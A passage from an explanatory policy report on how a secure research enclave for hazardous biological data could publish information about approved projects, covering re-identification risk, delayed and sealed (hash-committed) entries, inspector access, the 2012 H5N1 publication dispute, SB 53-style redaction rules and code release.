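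Other publications can weaken the anonymity. The University of Cambridge publishes its own summaries on its website every quarter, according to its *Non-technical summaries* page. Anyone who finds the same text in the Home Office's collection can tell where the work takes place. Northern Ireland publishes its summaries separately from the rest of the UK, and it accounts for only 0.9% of UK animal research (Cruddace, 2025, *Procedures carried out on animals in Northern Ireland, 2023*). Readers of those summaries can therefore rule out most UK laboratories.

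### How a reader could identify the laboratory

This example and all its numbers are invented. The enclave has 120 projects, six of which use BDL-4 data, and it publishes the generalised Northfield entry. The country has 40 laboratories that could do this kind of work, and a reader wants to know which one is doing it.

| What the reader uses | Laboratories left |
|---|---|
| A list of laboratories that could do the work | 40 |
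| The words "a university" in the entry | 26 |
| Public grants for modelling virus traits | 7 |
| Grants that began within six months of the approval | 2 |

The remaining laboratories are at Northfield and Southmere. A reader who picked one at random would be right half the time, compared with one time in 40 at the start.

The reader also learns what the project studies. Northfield's grant is titled "Predicting property P in virus family F", which gives the property and the virus family that the enclave removed from its entry. The entry adds that experts put the data at BDL-4, which the grant database doesn't show. Southmere may have no project in the enclave, but it could still attract a thief or a campaign of harassment.

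The small number of BDL-4 projects makes this worse. If the entry had omitted the level, the reader could still have found the two laboratories, but would have known only that the project was one of 120, 5% of which used BDL-4 data.

The enclave could give the year of approval instead of the quarter, which might leave five universities as possible applicants instead of two. It could also publish an entry only if at least ten laboratories matched the description. It could ask someone with an AI search tool to identify the applicant from a draft entry, but a draft that passes this test in March might fail in April if a funder announces a new grant.

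Even ten candidates would give little protection if they all worked on property P, because the reader would learn the property without identifying the laboratory. The enclave would need to count the candidates and also check that they studied different things.

A company that funded its own research would be harder to identify this way because it might have no public grant. If the entry described the applicant only as "an organisation", the reader might conclude that it was one of two universities when it was actually a company.

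### Delayed entries

The enclave could publish the full entry after a delay, once some of the danger has passed. Like the wait for the American review body's yearly report, the delay would hinder thieves and harassers but leave the public unable to object in time.

Animal research offers a precedent for a fixed limit on publication delays. Since 2021, EU countries have had to publish summaries of animal research projects within six months of authorising them, according to the European Animal Research Association. Six months would probably be too short for much BDL-4 work, but a fixed limit at least lets readers see when a publisher is late.

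NSABB suggested that researchers might hold back a finding until vaccines or treatments had been developed, tested and made widely available, rather than for a fixed period. An enclave could likewise publish the Northfield entry once there was a good vaccine against virus family F. There might never be one, so the enclave would also need a deadline for reviewing the delay.

Delaying publication does little to reduce the risk of revealing a project's danger rating. Readers in two years could learn just as much from "BDL-4" as readers today, and they might have better tools to act on it. If the enclave announced a publication date and then postponed it, readers could also infer that it still considered the project dangerous.

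### Counts of approvals, refusals and breaches

Yearly totals would reveal very little about the Northfield project. They would show whether the enclave ever refused anyone and whether breaches were becoming more common, but not whether any particular decision was sensible.

There are good precedents for making such figures compulsory. The 1986 Act requires the Home Office to publish yearly statistics on animal procedures and lay them before Parliament (Home Office, 2025). SB 53, a 2025 California law on developers of the most advanced AI models, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to report anonymised totals of "critical safety incidents" to the legislature and the governor every year from 2027 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

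The value of these totals depends on what they count. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. An enclave that copied this definition could report no breaches in a year when someone stole a dangerous model, if nobody had yet been hurt. An enclave could also report fewer refusals by persuading weak applicants to withdraw, so it should count withdrawals too.

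Publishing only counts of projects can still identify a project when the counts are small. In 2012, NIH checked 785 projects on regulated pathogens and toxins and classed ten as dual-use research of concern. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, seven of the ten were on influenza, and one each was on the pathogens that cause anthrax, plague and botulism. A count of one reveals almost as much as a register entry, because someone who found the few NIH grants on that pathogen would know that officials considered one of them worrying.

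Health TREs already avoid this problem in research results by blocking table rows that describe a single patient. An enclave could apply the same rule to its own figures and merge small categories. It would also have to stop readers from working out a hidden number by subtraction. If it reported 31 approvals, 28 of them at BDL-3, and left the BDL-4 figure blank, readers could work out that the missing figure was three.

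Totals can also be wrong in ways that readers can't detect. In July, the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain, 2025* (2026) first reported that four returns recorded the use of muscle-paralysing drugs. The Home Office corrected this to 13 in August. A reader with only the published total would have had little reason to doubt it, so someone independent should check an enclave's figures against its files.

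### Sealed entries

A sealed entry lets the enclave keep a project secret now and prove later that it hasn't rewritten the record. It relies on a hash function, which turns text of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to recover the text from the string.

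For the Northfield project, the steps would be:

1. The enclave writes the full entry, *m*.
2. It generates a long random value, *r*, and keeps it secret.
3. It puts both through the hash function *H* to get *c* = *H*(*m*, *r*).
4. It publishes *c* on 3 March and stores *m* and *r* securely.
5. When the danger has passed, it publishes *m* and *r*.
6. Anyone can now calculate *H*(*m*, *r*). If the result equals *c*, the entry is the one the enclave sealed.

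*SOBA* (2011) describes the same procedure for hiding ballot numbers during an election audit. Cryptographers call *c* a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a commitment must be hiding, so that *c* reveals nothing about *m*, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly open *c* to show a different text. *Trust but Verify* (2021) compares this to giving someone a locked box and keeping the key. The sender can no longer change the message, and the receiver can't read it until the sender hands over the key.

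The random value prevents anyone from working out an entry by guessing. Suppose every entry follows the same form, with 60 possible organisations, 30 virus families, 12 properties and 365 dates, which gives 60 × 30 × 12 × 365 = 7,884,000 possible entries. Without the random value, an ordinary computer could hash all of them within a minute or so and find the one that matched the published hash. Adding a 256-bit random value gives each possible entry 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷, far too many to try.

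The random value also prevents someone with a leaked draft from using the published hash to confirm that the draft is genuine. The enclave must generate a new value for each entry, because if it reused one, opening the first entry would let readers guess all the others.

Anthropic already does this for software flaws it has found but not yet disclosed. It publishes a hash of each finding's details in a public ledger. Until Anthropic has notified the software's maintainers, readers see only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds details as disclosure proceeds.

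Anthropic takes the date from its own records, and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. A reader can therefore be sure the text existed by the time the hash became public, but has to trust Anthropic about anything earlier. An enclave could avoid this weakness by sending each hash to an outside archive on the day of approval.

The public would learn very little from an entry while it stayed sealed. They could see how many entries there were and when the enclave had approved the projects, but could not tell whether the entries were truthful or whether every project had one. The enclave might also seal two versions of an entry and later open the more flattering one. To prevent this, an independent party would have to check that each project had exactly one hash.

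The enclave might also refuse to open an entry. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) argues that a government can compel someone to open a commitment if it has the commitment and knows the person can open it. An enclave that lost the random value could not comply, so its rules should require it to keep a secure copy elsewhere.

The enclave could also seal each field separately and open the harmless ones early. However, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which applies commitments to declarations about warheads, shows how opening some fields of an update can reveal details of earlier declarations that are still sealed. For example, if the enclave opened a later entry that read "Northfield's property P model, extended for a second year", readers would learn what the original sealed entry was about.

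### A full register for inspectors

An enclave could keep a complete register and show it only to independent inspectors or vetted members of the public, who would publish a report on whether the enclave had followed its rules and made reasonable decisions. The public could not check the projects themselves, but would know who the inspectors were, what they had criticised and whether the enclave had responded. If the enclave also published sealed entries, the inspectors could recalculate the hashes to confirm that they had read the original texts.

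The U.S. government's July 2026 policy on high-risk research is a partial precedent. Universities that propose potential dangerous gain-of-function research must have it reviewed by a group of at least five people with relevant expertise, and the policy encourages them to add members of the local community. Members may not review research in which they have a conflict of interest, and universities must protect sensitive information, for example through non-disclosure agreements. But the group reports to the funding agency and doesn't have to tell the public anything.

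Inspectors add some risk, because each could leak the whole register. Their report could also disclose too much if they explained a criticism in detail. For example, they could write that they had questioned the safeguards on three projects, but not that one of the three was about property P.

### Why vetted sharing failed in 2012

In late 2011, NSABB reviewed two unpublished papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and the other from Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands. The board recommended publishing the conclusions but not the details needed to repeat the work. It also urged the government to find a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* would consider withholding the details only if those people had a way to get them.

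No such system existed. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that a researcher named Steinbruner and his collaborators had seen the need for one about five years earlier, after studying a similar scenario. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that 22 experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2012 agreed unanimously that nobody could set one up quickly. Most favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay, but they set no date.

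People also disagreed about who should choose the readers. CIDRAP News' *Experts debate aspects of H5N1 transmission studies* reports that Fouchier's team wanted a broad group to decide, including health officials from countries with H5N1 infections. Those countries had some leverage because researchers needed their virus samples. The Congressional Research Service explains that an international agreement links access to the samples with a share in the benefits of the research. Some countries might have become less willing to send samples if they were denied access to the results.

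Export law made restricted sharing harder than full publication. Basic research is normally exempt from export controls, but only if the researchers share it openly. According to GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), the two teams lost this exemption when they agreed to limit who could see their work. When NSABB met again in March, the international experts could not read the revised papers until the American and Dutch governments issued special export licences. Even then, they saw only paper copies, which they had to return.

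Accounts differ on what officials told the board at that meeting. In its November report, NSABB wrote that officials had not yet found a suitable system but were still looking. Michael Imperiale, then a member, told NPR that the board had heard such a system "wouldn't be possible". Either way, members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to six to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's.

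The lack of a sharing system was only one reason for the change. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority also concluded that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm, and that the data might improve surveillance of the virus. The whole board, including those who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, still saw a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. *Nature*'s editors, however, decided not to consider limiting papers to selected readers in future.

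An enclave would have an easier task than the officials who, in 2012, were trying to reach scientists around the world who needed the details for their own work. It might need only a dozen inspectors, who could read the register on its premises and take no copies. It would also have time to choose them, whereas the officials started looking for a system when the papers were already awaiting publication.

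The legal problem could return if the enclave tried to reassure other countries by inviting foreign inspectors. Under the American rules that the Congressional Research Service described in 2013, showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. A one-line register entry might contain no controlled information, but a technical summary could contain some. An American enclave would need to settle this before its first inspection.

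The 2012 case is also a warning about who controls what inspectors see. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, accused US officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to change the board's mind, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). He also called the classified security briefing incomplete and useless, as quoted in Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. NIH answered these criticisms in a letter. Whoever was right, an enclave's inspectors would be harder to steer if they could open any file without asking and choose their own witnesses.

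### How to explain what is missing

Whichever design an enclave chose, readers would need to know when it had left something out. SB 53, which requires AI developers to publish safety documents, has a useful rule for this. Developers may remove information when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of removing it. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

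Under a similar rule, the Northfield entry might include this note: "The enclave has withheld this project's title to protect public safety, because the title would draw attention to hazardous research. The enclave has kept the full entry and will review this decision in March 2028."

The rule has two advantages for an enclave. "Public safety" covers information hazards directly, so the enclave would not have to stretch a national security exception to include them. "Necessary" is also a fairly demanding test, so an enclave would find it hard to justify removing a harmless title.

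But a truthful reason can be hazardous. If the enclave marked 15 withheld titles "trade secret" and five "public safety", it would show readers which five to investigate. SB 53 lets developers give a vaguer explanation when a precise one would cause the harm they are trying to prevent. The enclave could put the same general note on all 20 entries and publish the totals for each reason once a year. Readers would then know how often it cited public safety, but not for which projects.

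SB 53's redaction rule also leaves the decision to the developer and doesn't require anyone else to check it. Its five-year retention period might be too short for an enclave, which could delete a full entry before the hazard had passed. Nobody could then compare the redacted version with the original. An enclave should keep the full text for at least as long as any part remains secret.

### What to do about code

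Code needs its own rule because it can contain the method. An enclave could reasonably publish the code for its own tools, such as the software that controls access, records activity and checks outputs, and withhold the researchers' analysis code. Outside experts could then look for security flaws in the tools without learning anything about property P. The analysis code shows which measurements Dr Hale chose, how the model learned from them and what improved its predictions. OpenSAFELY publishes both kinds of code, but the only hazard it has to avoid is exposing patients' records.

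Some files would be hard to classify. A general program for loading virus data might be harmless until Dr Hale added a settings file listing the measurements that best predict property P. Comments, file names and old versions could also reveal those measurements. The enclave would therefore do better to publish only the tools its own staff maintain, and to keep everything in a project's folder private unless a reviewer releases it.

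Withholding the analysis could hide mistakes, as withholding the type H toxin's sequence did. The enclave should therefore ask a second approved team to rerun the code inside the enclave, then announce whether that team got the same results.

Commitments could help here too. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes an insurance company that wants to keep its model private but has to convince customers that it still uses the one that passed an audit. The company can publish a commitment to that model. An enclave could likewise publish a commitment to Dr Hale's model after inspectors had tested it. If Northfield later asked to take the model out, the inspectors could check that it was the same one. The enclave should make the commitment before Dr Hale sees the inspectors' tests, or Northfield could adjust the model to pass them.

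### Who should decide what to withhold

The enclave's operator knows the projects best but also gains from secrecy. If it withholds an entry, it avoids criticism of a bad decision, keeps commercial users happy and saves some work. Researchers may want to hide their plans from competitors. Approved projects might also embarrass a government that funds the enclave.

In 2012, several people argued over who should make such decisions about bird flu research. *Balancing scientific freedom and national security* (2012) reports that Georgetown University professors John Kraemer and Lawrence Gostin preferred a fair and transparent process run by research organisations to government limits. NSABB also wanted institutions to decide how to communicate their findings, guided by national and international discussions. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, did not want such questions left to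 interested scientists. He told CIDRAP News that how safe is safe enough is a question of values for society, "not a science question for experts who have a horse in the race."

Deciding whether to withhold an entry involves two judgements: how much its title would help someone do harm, and whether that risk outweighs the public's interest in knowing. Virologists and security specialists are best placed to make the first, but they have no special authority on the second. A panel that included both experts and lay members could make both judgements, as long as someone other than the operator appointed and paid its members.

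The operator would still need the power to withhold an entry before the panel reviews it, because publication can't be undone. It could withhold the entry provisionally and give the panel 30 days to confirm the decision. A confirmed decision would lapse after a set period unless the panel renewed it. If the panel missed the 30-day deadline, the case could go to a regulator, since publishing the entry automatically might release dangerous information only because the panel was late.

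The panel should also review a sample of entries that the operator published in full. Otherwise, it would catch excessive secrecy but miss entries that disclose too much. The July policy's audits of applicants who deny doing dangerous research follow the same logic, since the most serious mistakes may be in files that nobody has flagged.

Each year, the panel could publish how many of the operator's decisions to withhold details it had reviewed and how many it had overturned. Suppose it had reviewed 40 and ordered the operator to release details in six. Readers would learn that the operator had been somewhat too secretive and that the panel was willing to overrule it. If the panel had overturned none in five years, the operator might have excellent judgement or the panel might be reluctant to overrule it, and the inspectors should read the panel's files to find out.
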